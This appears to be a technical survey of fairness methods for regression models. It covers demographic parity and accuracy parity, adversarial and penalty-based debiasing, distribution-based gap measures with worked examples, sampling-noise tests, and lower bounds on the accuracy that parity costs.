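# Reducing group gaps in regression models without adversarial training: methods and accuracy costs

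## Group gaps in regression and the two ways of training against them

A regression model predicts a number from other facts about a person, such as income from age and occupation, or a first-year grade from earlier test scores. A group gap is a systematic difference between demographic groups in the predictions or in the size of the prediction errors. These gaps matter because lenders, schools and employers act on the predictions. Two families of methods try to reduce the gaps during training. One trains a second neural network, the adversary, against the model. The other adds a fixed penalty for the gap to the error that training minimises.

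In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, for example, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) fitted a gradient-boosted regressor (a sum of many small decision trees) to the logarithm of personal income, using 207,019 Californian records from the 2018 American Community Survey. The nine predictors included age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex, but not race. On held-out records, the model explained 58 per cent of the variance in log income. When predictions for White and non-White adults were matched by rank, they still differed by an average of 0.1865 on the log scale, or roughly 20 per cent in predicted income.

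### The regression set-up, and why deleting the group label fails

Each record consists of features $X$, a continuous target $Y$ and a sensitive attribute $A$, the group label, which is 0 or 1 in the simplest case. A predictor $f$ turns the features into a number $f(X)$. Ordinary training minimizes the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2]$, which does not involve $A$. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, assume that the developer has $A$ during training but not when the model is in use. This assumption is realistic because rules such as the EU's data protection regulation often prohibit direct use of sensitive data, as Zhao (2021) points out in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*.

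Leaving $A$ out of the features does not close the gap, as the Californian model shows. For a linear predictor $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ the reason fits on one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=0]=w\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid A=0]\big).$$

If the groups differ on average in schooling, occupation or hours worked, and the model puts weight on those features, its average predictions for the groups will also differ unless the differences happen to cancel. This is usually called redundant encoding, meaning that the other features carry much of the information in the group label.

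In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) used survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades, once with all features and once without race and sex. Removing race and sex raised the root mean squared error from 0.873 to 0.894, so they had carried a little information that the other features lacked. But the second model still used entrance-test scores and earlier grades, which the researchers believe race and sex also influence. When they simulated the same students with a different race, using a causal model they had to assume, the second model's predictions still shifted, though less than the first's.

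Deleting the protected attribute can even create a gap. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a car insurer predicts accident rates from the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. With colour as the only input, the model wrongly predicts higher accident rates for that group. A linear model with both colour and race as inputs can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving the part that reflects aggression.

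### Demographic parity, accuracy parity and the quarrel over which to want

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that $f(X)$ be independent of $A$. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, write it for a real-valued prediction as

$$P[f(X)\ge z\mid A=a]=P[f(X)\ge z]\quad\text{for every group } a \text{ and every value } z.$$

Demographic parity in regression means that, for every cut-off $z$, the same share of each group scores above $z$. This is a much stronger requirement than parity for a yes/no classifier, which concerns a single cut-off. It is useful because people who decide on loans or admissions often work with a score and set the threshold themselves, and parity gives equal selection rates across groups at any threshold they choose.

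A weaker version of demographic parity requires only that the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=a]$ be the same for every group. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) argue that this is often what people want, for instance when they want average credit scores to be comparable across groups. In such cases, they argue, requiring predictions to be fully independent of the group also constrains their spread, tails and shape for no benefit.

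Accuracy parity concerns the errors instead. As Chi and colleagues define it, a predictor satisfies accuracy parity when

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2\mid A=0]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2\mid A=1],$$

and the absolute difference between the two sides is the error gap.

A predictor can satisfy accuracy parity without satisfying demographic parity, and vice versa. A perfect predictor, with $f(X)=Y$ for everyone, has zero error in both groups, so accuracy parity holds. But if the true values differ between the groups, so do the predictions, and demographic parity fails. A predictor that returns the same constant $c$ for everyone satisfies demographic parity, but its error in group $a$ is $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid A=a)+(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a]-c)^2$, which will usually differ between groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the point about perfect predictors for classification, and concludes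 that demographic parity may severely reduce a model's usefulness where the groups' base rates differ.

A model can reach accuracy parity by getting worse for the group it used to predict well. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prefer to limit each group's error, a criterion they call bounded group loss. If no model can meet the limit for some group, that is a sign that the developer needs more data or better features for that group.

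People disagree about whether demographic parity should be a goal. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) traces the criterion to collectivist egalitarianism, a view of justice that looks at how groups fare, and records two standard objections, that parity is not meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency. It also says that parity may amount to discrimination against qualified candidates when legitimate factors explain a difference in outcomes. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) says that imposing parity in such a case means choosing the wrong model.

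On the other side, Agarwal and colleagues connect parity to affirmative action and to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) reports that parity is used in human resources, and notes that models optimised for accuracy rarely satisfy it by chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that a study of minority overrepresentation in the Dutch criminal justice system used parity.

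Much of this dispute depends on what the target measures. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. A perfect predictor of arrests would reproduce the policing pattern, so its accuracy would not make it fair. If the target is a sound measure of what matters, that argument does not apply, and the case for parity has to rest on a view about how society should distribute loans or jobs, which the data cannot settle.

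Recent work on regression has mostly moved away from requiring full distributional parity. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, say this requirement is often too restrictive and enforce parity only at selected quantiles or score thresholds. Wang and colleagues let the groups' distributions differ by up to a user-set tolerance.

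### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, describe the version of adversarial debiasing that Petrulionyte and colleagues cite for their adversarial baseline in 2026. This version uses two models. The predictor, with weights $W$, computes a prediction $\hat y$ from the features. Its loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, which in regression would be the squared error. The adversary, with weights $U$, estimates the sensitive attribute from $\hat y$, and its loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is high when that estimate is poor. For a categorical attribute, this loss is cross-entropy, which penalises giving the true group a low probability.

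Training repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the predictions for a batch of records and pass them to the adversary.
2. Change $U$ a little in the direction that lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$, so that the adversary gets better at recovering the group.
3. Compute two gradients with respect to the predictor's weights: $g=\nabla_W L_{\text{pred}}$ and $h=\nabla_W L_{\text{adv}}$.
4. Change $W$ by a small step against the direction $g-\mathrm{proj}_h\,g-\alpha h$.

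In the last step, $g$ lowers the prediction error. The projection removes the part of $g$ that lies along $h$, because a step that improves the predictions might otherwise also lower the adversary's loss. The term $\alpha h$ raises the adversary's loss, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Since $g-\mathrm{proj}_h\,g$ is perpendicular to $h$, a step of size $\eta$ changes the adversary's loss by about $+\eta\alpha\lVert h\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

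Adversarial training targets demographic parity if the adversary receives only $\hat y$, and equalized odds if it also receives the true outcome $Y$. Equalized odds means that the prediction is independent of the group among people with the same true outcome.

The goal is for the adversary to do no better with the prediction than without it. For demographic parity, the lowest cross-entropy that any adversary can reach from $\hat y$ is the conditional entropy $H(A\mid\hat Y)$, which measures the uncertainty about the group that remains once the prediction is known. This equals $H(A)$ if the prediction and the group are independent, and is smaller otherwise. So demographic parity holds if even the best possible adversary cannot get below $H(A)$, which is about 0.69 for two equally common groups.

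The proof assumes that both networks converge, that the adversary is optimal, and that the adversary's loss is convex in $U$ and concave in $W$. Zhang and colleagues concede that most neural networks do not satisfy these conditions. The guarantee also covers only the relationships the adversary can fit, so a linear adversary can rule out only linear relationships.

A toy classification problem in the paper shows what the method does when it works. A coin flip $r$ decides the group. A hidden quantity $v$ varies randomly around $r$, and $u$ and $w$ are separate noisy readings of $v$. The task is to predict whether $w$ is positive from $r$ and $u$. Ordinary logistic regression put a weight of about 0.7 on both $r$ and $u$. Deleting $r$ would not have helped, since $u$ is on average one unit higher in one group. With the adversary, the weights became 0.6 on $u$ and −0.6 on $r$. The prediction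 then depends on $u-r$, which has the same distribution in both groups. As with the red cars, the model needed the group label to cancel the group difference in $u$.

The paper's test on census data is also a classification task, with equalized odds as the goal, so it provides little direct evidence about regression. The model predicted whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent, and the error rates of men and women became similar. However, the false positive rate rose from 2.5 to 6.5 per cent among women, and the false negative rate rose from 37 to 43 per cent among men. Some of the gap therefore closed because these errors became more common, which the small fall in overall accuracy does not show.

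Chi and colleagues carry the idea over to regression. Their predictor has two parts: a network $g$ that computes a representation $Z=g(X)$, the vector of numbers inside the model, and a final layer $h$, the head, that turns $Z$ into the prediction. (These letters now stand for networks, not gradients.) The adversary $k$ reads the representation together with the true target:

$$\min_{g,h}\max_{k}\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(g(X)),Y\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(A,\,k(g(X),Y)\big),$$

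where CE is the adversary's cross-entropy. The goal here is accuracy parity. In both papers the training has to find a balance between two opposed objectives, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call their method "hard to get right".

### Adding a fixed penalty instead

The alternative drops the second network and measures the gap with a formula:

$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2}_{\text{prediction error}}+\;\lambda\cdot\underbrace{D(\text{group }0,\ \text{group }1)}_{\text{distance between groups}}.$$

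Here $D$ measures the distance between the two groups' predictions or representations, and the penalty weight $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much that distance counts relative to prediction error. Training minimises this single objective. An adversary also measures how far apart the groups are, but its measure changes at every step as its weights change.

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) develops penalties of this kind for linear and logistic regression. The group penalty takes every pair with one person from each group and multiplies the difference between their predictions by a weight that is larger when their true outcomes are similar. It then averages over all pairs and squares the result. If every pair has the same weight, the penalty is proportional to the squared gap between the groups' mean predictions. The paper's own weights make the penalty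 compare mainly people with similar outcomes, which is a different goal from demographic parity. The penalties are convex, so the objective has no false minima in which the optimisation could get stuck, but this advantage disappears once $f$ is a neural network.

A small example shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose two groups of equal size have best predictions that average 40 and 50 (thousand dollars), the model can shift each group's predictions up or down, and $D$ is the square of the gap between the groups' mean predictions. Narrowing the gap from 10 to $\delta$ moves each group by $(10-\delta)/2$ and adds $(10-\delta)^2/4$ to the mean squared error. Minimising $(10-\delta)^2/4+\lambda\delta^2$ gives $\delta=10/(1+4\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.25$ the gap is 5 and the added error is 6.25. At $\lambda=1$ the gap is 2 and the added error is 16. Closing the gap completely would add 25, but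 no finite $\lambda$ does this, because shrinking an already small gap barely lowers a squared penalty. A penalty on the unsquared gap would close it at $\lambda=5$.

Real models are more limited because they can shift a group's predictions only through features that encode the group. Berk and colleagues note that as $\lambda$ grows without limit, their model tends towards a constant prediction for everyone, which is perfectly fair by their measures but useless.

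The choice of $D$ also determines the goal of training. Petrulionyte and colleagues penalise the variance of the average prediction across values of $A$, which for two groups is the squared mean gap times the product of the groups' shares. They warn that adversaries and common dependence penalties push towards full independence, and can therefore reduce accuracy even when the average predictions are already equal. Their penalty needs only the group averages when there are two groups, but for a continuous sensitive attribute they have to fit a second model to estimate the average prediction at each value, which turns the single minimisation into a nested one.

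### Where a method can act

A developer can intervene at several points, including the data, the representation and the prediction. Intervening on the data means altering the features or targets before fitting anything. At the representation, the aim is for $Z$ to have the same distribution in both groups, because any prediction computed from $Z$ will then also have the same distribution in both groups, whatever the head does. This guarantee is strong, but enforcing it may remove information that the head could have used without opening a gap. At the prediction, $D$ compares only the final numbers, so the guarantee covers only that output.

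The fourth option is to adjust predictions after training. Wang and colleagues take each person's rank within their own group and return the value at that rank in an adjusted distribution. On the Californian data, aiming for full parity removed more than 90 per cent of the held-out gap and lowered $R^2$, the share of variance explained, by 0.0078 from 0.5817. This is a small loss of accuracy, so a penalty during training needs some advantage over the adjustment to be worth using. One advantage is that a penalty needs the group label only during training, while the adjustment needs it for every new person, which the set-up of Chi and colleagues rules out.

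For a developer in that position, the open questions are whether a fixed penalty closes the gap on people outside the training data, whether training with it is more stable than training against an adversary, and how much it reduces accuracy and for which group.

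## Measuring the gap before changing the model

A developer who wants to close a gap first has to measure it on records not used in training. The choice of measure matters because, even among reasonable measures, which of two models has the larger gap can depend on the one used. On a small sample, almost any measure will show a gap where none exists.

### Formulas and a worked example

Let $F_a(t)=P[f(X)\le t\mid A=a]$ be the cumulative distribution curve of group $a$, the share of the group with a prediction of at most $t$. The quantile function $Q_a(q)$ reverses this and gives the prediction at rank $q$, so that $Q_a(0.5)$ is the group's median. With $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ for the mean and variance of the group's predictions, the usual measures are

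$$\text{mean gap}=|\mu_0-\mu_1|,\qquad \text{variance gap}=|\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2|,\qquad \mathrm{KS}=\max_t|F_0(t)-F_1(t)|,$$

$$W_1=\int_0^1|Q_0(q)-Q_1(q)|\,dq,\qquad W_2=\Big(\int_0^1\big(Q_0(q)-Q_1(q)\big)^2dq\Big)^{1/2}.$$

KS is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are Wasserstein distances.

Suppose the predictions are (2, 4, 9) in one group and (1, 5, 6) in the other. The means are 5 and 4, so the mean gap is 1. The variances are 26/3 and 14/3, so the variance gap is 4. The Wasserstein distances pair the predictions by rank: 2 with 1, 4 with 5, and 9 with 6. The differences are 1, −1 and 3. Their mean absolute value is $W_1=5/3$, and the square root of their mean square is $W_2=\sqrt{11/3}\approx1.91$. The cumulative curves differ by at most one person out of three, so KS is 1/3. If the groups differ in size, the integrals still work because both quantile functions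 have a value at every rank between 0 and 1.

$W_1$ also equals the area between the two cumulative curves. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) uses this to relate $W_1$ to selection rates. The vertical distance between the curves at $t$ is the difference in selection rates at a cut-off of $t$, and $W_1$ adds up that difference over all cut-offs. In the example, the curves are 1/3 apart between 1 and 2, between 4 and 5, and between 6 and 9, so the area is again 5/3.

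$W_1$ is never smaller than the mean gap. A group's average prediction is the area under its quantile function, so

$$|\mu_0-\mu_1|=\Big|\int_0^1\big(Q_0(q)-Q_1(q)\big)\,dq\Big|$$
$$\le\int_0^1\big|Q_0(q)-Q_1(q)\big|\,dq=W_1.$$

$W_1$ and the mean gap are equal when one group's predictions are at least as high at every rank. In the example, the middle pair has the opposite order, so $W_1$ is larger. The inequality is a useful check on published results. If a table gives a $W_1$ below the mean gap for the same predictions on the same scale, one of the numbers is wrong or mislabeled. This is also true when both numbers are averages over repeated runs.

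### What each measure can miss

Two groups can have the same mean score but very different shares of high and low scorers. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The first draft of its rules compared the groups' mean scores, and a revised draft compared the share of each group above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that both measures can miss differences between groups. In one of its examples, two groups have normally distributed scores with a mean and median of 50 but different spreads, and they come out perfectly equal on both measures. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, about 14 per cent of the wider group scores above 65, against 0.6 per cent of the narrower group. With a cut-off of 35, the narrower group has the advantage, because almost nobody in it falls below the cut-off, while 14 per cent of the wider group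 does.

KS would detect this difference, but it does not depend on how far apart the values are. If the 9 in the worked example became 900, KS would still be 1/3, while $W_1$ would rise from 5/3 to almost 299.

Wasserstein distances have the opposite weakness because they depend on the target's units. Converting the target from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies $W_1$ by 1,000, and taking logarithms changes it by a factor that depends on the data, so $W_1$ means little without the scale. Franks and Miroshnikov describe a rank-based variant that averages the difference in selection rates over cut-offs at the model's scores. It equals 1/6 in the worked example and would still be 1/6 if the 9 became 900.

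### Which kind of equality to measure

These formulas compare predictions over everyone, which suits demographic parity. Separation, the regression counterpart of equalized odds, compares people with the same true outcome, and accuracy parity compares errors. To see how these goals conflict, suppose the true values are 40, 40, 40 and 60 in group 0, and 40, 60, 60 and 60 in group 1.

| Predictor | Group 0 | Group 1 | Mean gap | Separation | Mean squared error (group 0, group 1) |
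|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40, 40, 40, 60 | 40, 60, 60, 60 | 10 | Yes | 0, 0 |
| Cautious | 40, 40, 40, 50 | 40, 50, 50, 50 | 5 | Yes | 25, 75 |
| Rank-averaged | 40, 50, 50, 60 | 40, 50, 50, 60 | 0 | No | 50, 50 |
| Constant | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | Yes | 100, 100 |

The cautious predictor treats people with the same true value alike, but its error is three times as large in group 1, which has more high values. The rank-averaged predictor gives each person the average of the two groups' true values at that person's rank. It achieves parity and equal errors, but people with a true value of 40 get an average prediction of 46.7 in group 0 and 40 in group 1. Although the errors are equal in size, its predictions are on average 5 too high in group 0 and 5 too low in group 1.

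Only the constant predictor meets all three goals, and in this example parity and separation together rule out most other predictors. Suppose that in both groups, people with a true value of 40 get an average prediction of $a$ and people with a true value of 60 get an average of $b$. The group averages are then $(3a+b)/4$ and $(a+3b)/4$, which differ by $|a-b|/2$. Closing the mean gap requires $a=b$, so the average prediction is the same for low and high outcomes.

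*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves general results of this kind for two groups and a yes/no outcome. It adds sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. If the groups have different base rates (shares of positive outcomes), then a score with both parity and separation carries no information about the outcome, only a perfect score can have both separation and sufficiency, and no score can have both parity and sufficiency.

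These statements concern exact equality, and the practical conflict can be modest. For a yes/no decision that satisfies separation, the gap in selection rates equals the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the paper's Californian income data, the base rates of White and non-White respondents differ by 8.6 percentage points. The best decision rule that satisfies separation has true and false positive rates that differ by about 0.64, so its selection rates differ by about 5.5 points. For men and women in the Adult Income census data, whose base rates differ by 19.9 points, the same calculation gives a gap of almost 13 points.

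Parity is the easiest goal to audit because it doesn't require true outcomes. Outside auditors often lack outcome data, and some of it, such as arrest records, may be unreliable. Separation does require outcomes, so it suits cases where the recorded outcome is a sound measure of what matters. In those cases, it guards against unequal predictions for people who would do equally well. Separation is harder to measure in regression because few people share exactly the same outcome, and *FairReweighing* (2025) notes that almost no existing measures handle a continuous sensitive attribute. Comparing errors suits services such as speech recognition, where inaccuracy is itself the harm. Agarwal and colleagues give this example for their limit on each group's error.

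### Why a longer checklist does not settle it

Checking many criteria at once does not let a developer avoid this choice. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can establish that two groups' data have the same distribution if the data can take infinitely many values. In their set-up, each criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of the data. Given $m$ criteria, they reweight one group's distribution on $m+2$ separate regions. Keeping all $m$ averages and the total probability unchanged imposes only $m+1$ equations on the $m+2$ weights, so some reweighting satisfies them all and still changes the distribution.

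Comparing only means and variances can miss a gap between groups. If one group's predictions are (4, 4, 7) and the other's are (3, 6, 6), both groups have a mean of 5 and a variance of 2, yet $W_1$ is 4/3, and a cut-off at 5 selects one person from the first group and two from the second. The paper also reports a test on real data, in which researchers adjusted the groups in three classification datasets until the average of every feature agreed exactly. A permutation test using maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance, still detected a difference between the groups in all three ($p=0.001$).

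The theorem is less of a problem for anyone who only wants to check parity of the predictions. KS and $W_1$ compare the curves at every cut-off, so each is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The paper also uses "unfairness" broadly, to cover any difference between the groups' data. Two groups can differ in age without a model treating anyone badly, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

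### How far the measures agree in practice

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, trained 22 models on each of three datasets: law students' grades, crime in US communities and medical insurance costs. They used Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, to check whether different measures of parity ranked the models alike. Two measures that compare cumulative curves, one of them KS, correlated closely, at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 on the three datasets. KS and a density-ratio measure, which trains a classifier to predict the group from the model's output, correlated at 0.95, 0.81 and 0.44. Two measures of separation correlated at 0.86, 0.64 and −0.17, so they had no clear relation on the insurance data.

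Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad found one source of the trouble in their follow-up, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025). The density-ratio measure averages the odds that a prediction comes from one group and not the other. If the classifier's probability rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, the odds jump from 999 to 9,999, so a few records can dominate the average. One model on the crime data had a reading of 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 lowered it to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 lowered it to 0.94. Replacing the measure's logistic classifier with a polynomial-kernel one reordered the models almost completely, with correlations of 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 between the two versions.

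Parity between two groups is computationally tractable to measure, since KS and $W_1$ can be calculated by sorting the predictions. Both papers describe fairness in regression as computationally intractable to measure, which is too strong for parity between two groups but fits separation better.

Some audits convert the numeric target into a yes/no outcome, but whether the model counts as fair can then depend on the cutoff. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, tried this on 11 datasets. They cut each target at its mean, at its median and at a threshold from earlier studies, fitted a classification tree, and compared the groups' rates of favourable predictions. If differences of up to 0.1 count as fair, as they do in the paper, the verdict in three datasets (wine quality, drug use and Parkinson's symptoms) depends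 on which of the three cutoffs is used.

The drug data show why. The target runs from 0 (never used cocaine) to 6 (used it yesterday), and the difference between men and women was 0.05 when the target was cut at the mean, 0.181 at the median and 0.101 at the published threshold. The median separates people who have ever used cocaine from people who never have, while the published threshold concerns use within the past year. The paper also reports sign changes under a fourth cut, made by a clustering algorithm, but these may only reflect the arbitrary order in which the algorithm numbers its clusters.

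The mean gap also does not predict whether a model will count as fair after thresholding. With regression trees and rescaled targets, the mean gap was 0.044 for both Parkinson's symptoms and student grades. After thresholding, the difference was 0.078 for Parkinson's symptoms, which counts as fair, and 0.139 for student grades, which does not. The trees had a mean squared error of 0.000 on eight of the 11 datasets, so they had probably memorised the records. These gaps may therefore describe the true outcomes more than predictions for new people, but the two measures still disagree.

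Filippi and colleagues found a similar problem in real hiring scores. A recruitment company scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 with ten models and used 50 as its cut-off. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to gender and ethnicity for each model, which gave 20 cases. In four cases, the result at 50 differed from the result at the median, and three of those four showed a violation only at 50. A developer who knows the cut-off should therefore report selection rates at that cut-off as well as a distance over the whole score range.

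### Sampling noise

Two finite samples from the same distribution almost always have a positive measured distance, even though the true distance is zero. For normally distributed predictions with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected mean gap between two such samples is about $0.8\,\sigma\sqrt{1/n_0+1/n_1}$. With $\sigma=10$ and groups of 1,000 and 50 people, this is 1.16. The expected $W_1$ is at least as large, by the inequality above. When one group is much smaller than the other, its size largely determines this noise. Enlarging the big group to 100,000 lowers the expected mean gap only to 1.13, while enlarging the small group to 1,000 lowers it to 0.36.

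A permutation baseline shows how large a gap chance alone would produce:

1. Calculate the gap on held-out records.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the records, keeping the group sizes, and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000.
4. Compare the real gap with the shuffled ones. If it exceeds 95 per cent of them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In the worked example, there are ten ways to divide the six predictions into two groups of three. Across these divisions, $W_1$ ranges from 5/3 to 13/3 and averages 2.53. The measured value of 5/3 is the smallest possible, so it is not evidence of a group difference.

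This test is exact when the hypothesis is full demographic parity, but it can mislead when the hypothesis is only that the means or the average errors are equal (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*). The problem is that shuffling mixes the groups and gives both the same spread. For example, one group might have 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 5, and the other 50 people and a standard deviation of 20, with equal true means. The difference between the sample means then has a standard deviation of 2.83, but the standard deviation of the shuffled differences is only 0.95, so a test meant to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time does so about half the time. The remedy is to divide the difference by its estimated standard error, $\sqrt{s_0^2/n_0+s_1^2/n_1}$, in the real data and in every shuffle.

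Failing to find a gap does not prove that there is none. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a permutation test almost never detected differences of 0.15 to 0.2 between two groups' average losses, although a rival method detected some of them. To show that a gap is small, a developer has to reverse the test and start from the hypothesis that the distance is at least some tolerance $\Delta_0$. The test that del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, derive rejects this hypothesis for $W_2$, at the 5 per cent level, when

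$$\widehat W_2^{\,2}<\Delta_0^2-1.64\,\hat\sigma_W\sqrt{\tfrac1{n_0}+\tfrac1{n_1}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_W$ is an estimate of the distance's own sampling variability. The test relies on large samples. In a simulation where $\sigma_W^2$ was 4, the estimate was 5.98 with 50 people per group and 4.07 with 10,000.

The permutation baseline treats the model as fixed. Retraining the model on repeated random splits of the records into training and test sets also shows how much the gap varies with the training data. Matsui Smola and Smola used ten such splits and point out that, because the splits reuse the same records, the intervals hold only for that dataset.

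## Calculating the least accuracy that parity can cost

Before changing a model, a developer can calculate how much accuracy it must lose to satisfy demographic parity. Part of this calculation requires only the true outcomes in each group and applies to every model that satisfies parity, regardless of training method.

### A lower bound on the groups' errors

Let $e_a$ be the model's error in group $a$, meaning the mean absolute error for $p=1$ and the root mean squared error for $p=2$. Let $Y_a$ be the distribution of true outcomes in that group and $f_a$ the distribution of predictions. Zhao proves that any predictor with exact demographic parity satisfies

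$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;W_p(Y_0,Y_1).$$

The proof is short. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through the predictions cannot be shorter than the direct route:

$$W_p(Y_0,Y_1)\le W_p(Y_0,f_0)+W_p(f_0,f_1)+W_p(f_1,Y_1).$$

Under parity, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the same distribution, so the middle term is zero. Each outer term $W_p(Y_a,f_a)$ is at most $e_a$, because it is the least average distance over all ways of pairing outcomes with predictions, and pairing each person's outcome with their own prediction gives an average distance of $e_a$.

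In the earlier example with four people per group, the $W_2$ distance between the groups' true values is $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$. The rank-averaged predictor had parity and a root mean squared error of 7.07 in each group, so the two groups' errors sum to exactly the bound. Predicting 50 for everyone also gave parity, but the two groups' errors sum to 20.

$W_1$ is never smaller than the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, so under parity the groups' mean absolute errors must sum to at least that difference. If average incomes differ by 10,000 dollars, at least one group has a mean absolute error of 5,000 dollars or more.

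The bound is zero when the outcomes have the same distribution in both groups. A perfect predictor would then satisfy parity, but an imperfect one might not, because the features may be more informative in one group and make the predictions for that group vary more.

If the developer tolerates a distance of up to $\epsilon$ between the groups' predictions, the middle term is at most $\epsilon$ and the bound falls to $W_p(Y_0,Y_1)-\epsilon$. Noise causes more trouble. The inequality still holds, but some of the error would be there without parity. Let $e_a^*$ be the lowest error that any predictor can reach in group $a$, and $f_a^*$ the distribution of that predictor's outputs. Zhao's bound on the excess error is

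$$(e_0-e_0^*)+(e_1-e_1^*)\;\ge\;W_p(f_0^*,f_1^*)-2(e_0^*+e_1^*)-\epsilon.$$

This bound can become useless at modest noise levels. Suppose outcomes are 10 plus noise in one group and 6 plus noise in the other, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the features carry no further information. For exact parity and $p=2$, the right-hand side is $4-2(1+1)=0$. But the model with parity that minimizes the sum of the two errors predicts 8 for everyone, which gives each group an error of $\sqrt5$ and a total excess of about 2.47.

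### The best predictor with parity when the model may use the label

The smallest increase in mean squared error that parity requires can be calculated exactly if the model may use the group label when it predicts. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen et al., 2020) starts from the best unconstrained predictor, $f^*(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,A=a]$. Any other predictor $g$ has a mean squared error equal to the unavoidable noise plus $\mathbb{E}[(f^*-g)^2]$. Parity therefore raises the error by at least the smallest average squared change to $f^*$ that gives every group the same distribution of predictions.

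To find it, first fix some common distribution. The cheapest way to move a group's predictions onto it keeps them in order, so that the lowest prediction becomes the lowest value and so on. Next, choose the common distribution one rank at a time. At rank $u$ the groups' original predictions are $Q_0(u)$ and $Q_1(u)$, and both must become a single value $q$. With population shares $r_0$ and $r_1$, the cost $r_0(Q_0(u)-q)^2+r_1(Q_1(u)-q)^2$ is smallest at the weighted average. This gives

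$$\bar Q(u)=r_0Q_0(u)+r_1Q_1(u),\qquad g^*(x,a)=\bar Q\big(F_a(f^*(x,a))\big).$$

The distribution with quantile function $\bar Q$ is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' prediction distributions, which means it has the smallest weighted average of squared $W_2$ distances to them. The theorem covers any finite number of groups and assumes that each group's predictions have a density, which rules out ties.

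The formula gives each person the common quantile at their rank within their own group. Suppose the 70th percentile of predicted salaries is 60,000 dollars in a group that makes up 80 per cent of applicants, and 50,000 in the other group. Everyone at the 70th percentile of either group gets a prediction of 58,000. The average prediction over all applicants does not change.

In practice the developer trains an ordinary model and estimates the ranks and quantiles from further records, which need features and group labels but no outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny bit of random noise to break ties. They prove that the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance after the adjustment is at most $6/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of these records in the smaller group. The guarantee holds for any base model and data distribution. The bound is 0.06 with 10,000 records, but with 50 it is 0.84,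 which is too high to guarantee much.

### What each step towards parity costs, and who pays

Wang and colleagues extend the calculation to partial parity, where the groups' predictions may stay a chosen distance apart. Let $\Delta^*(u)=Q_0(u)-Q_1(u)$ be the original gap at rank $u$ and $\Delta(u)$ the gap after adjustment. If the adjustment moves the two groups' predictions at that rank by $d_0$ and $d_1$, the cost splits into two parts:

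$$r_0d_0^2+r_1d_1^2=(r_0d_0+r_1d_1)^2+r_0r_1(d_0-d_1)^2.$$

The first part is the squared shift in the weighted average. Shifting the average does nothing to the gap, so the best adjustment leaves it alone and this part is zero. The second part depends on $d_0-d_1$, which is the change in the gap. Averaging over ranks gives

$$\text{added mean squared error}=r_0r_1\int_0^1\big(\Delta^*(u)-\Delta(u)\big)^2du.$$

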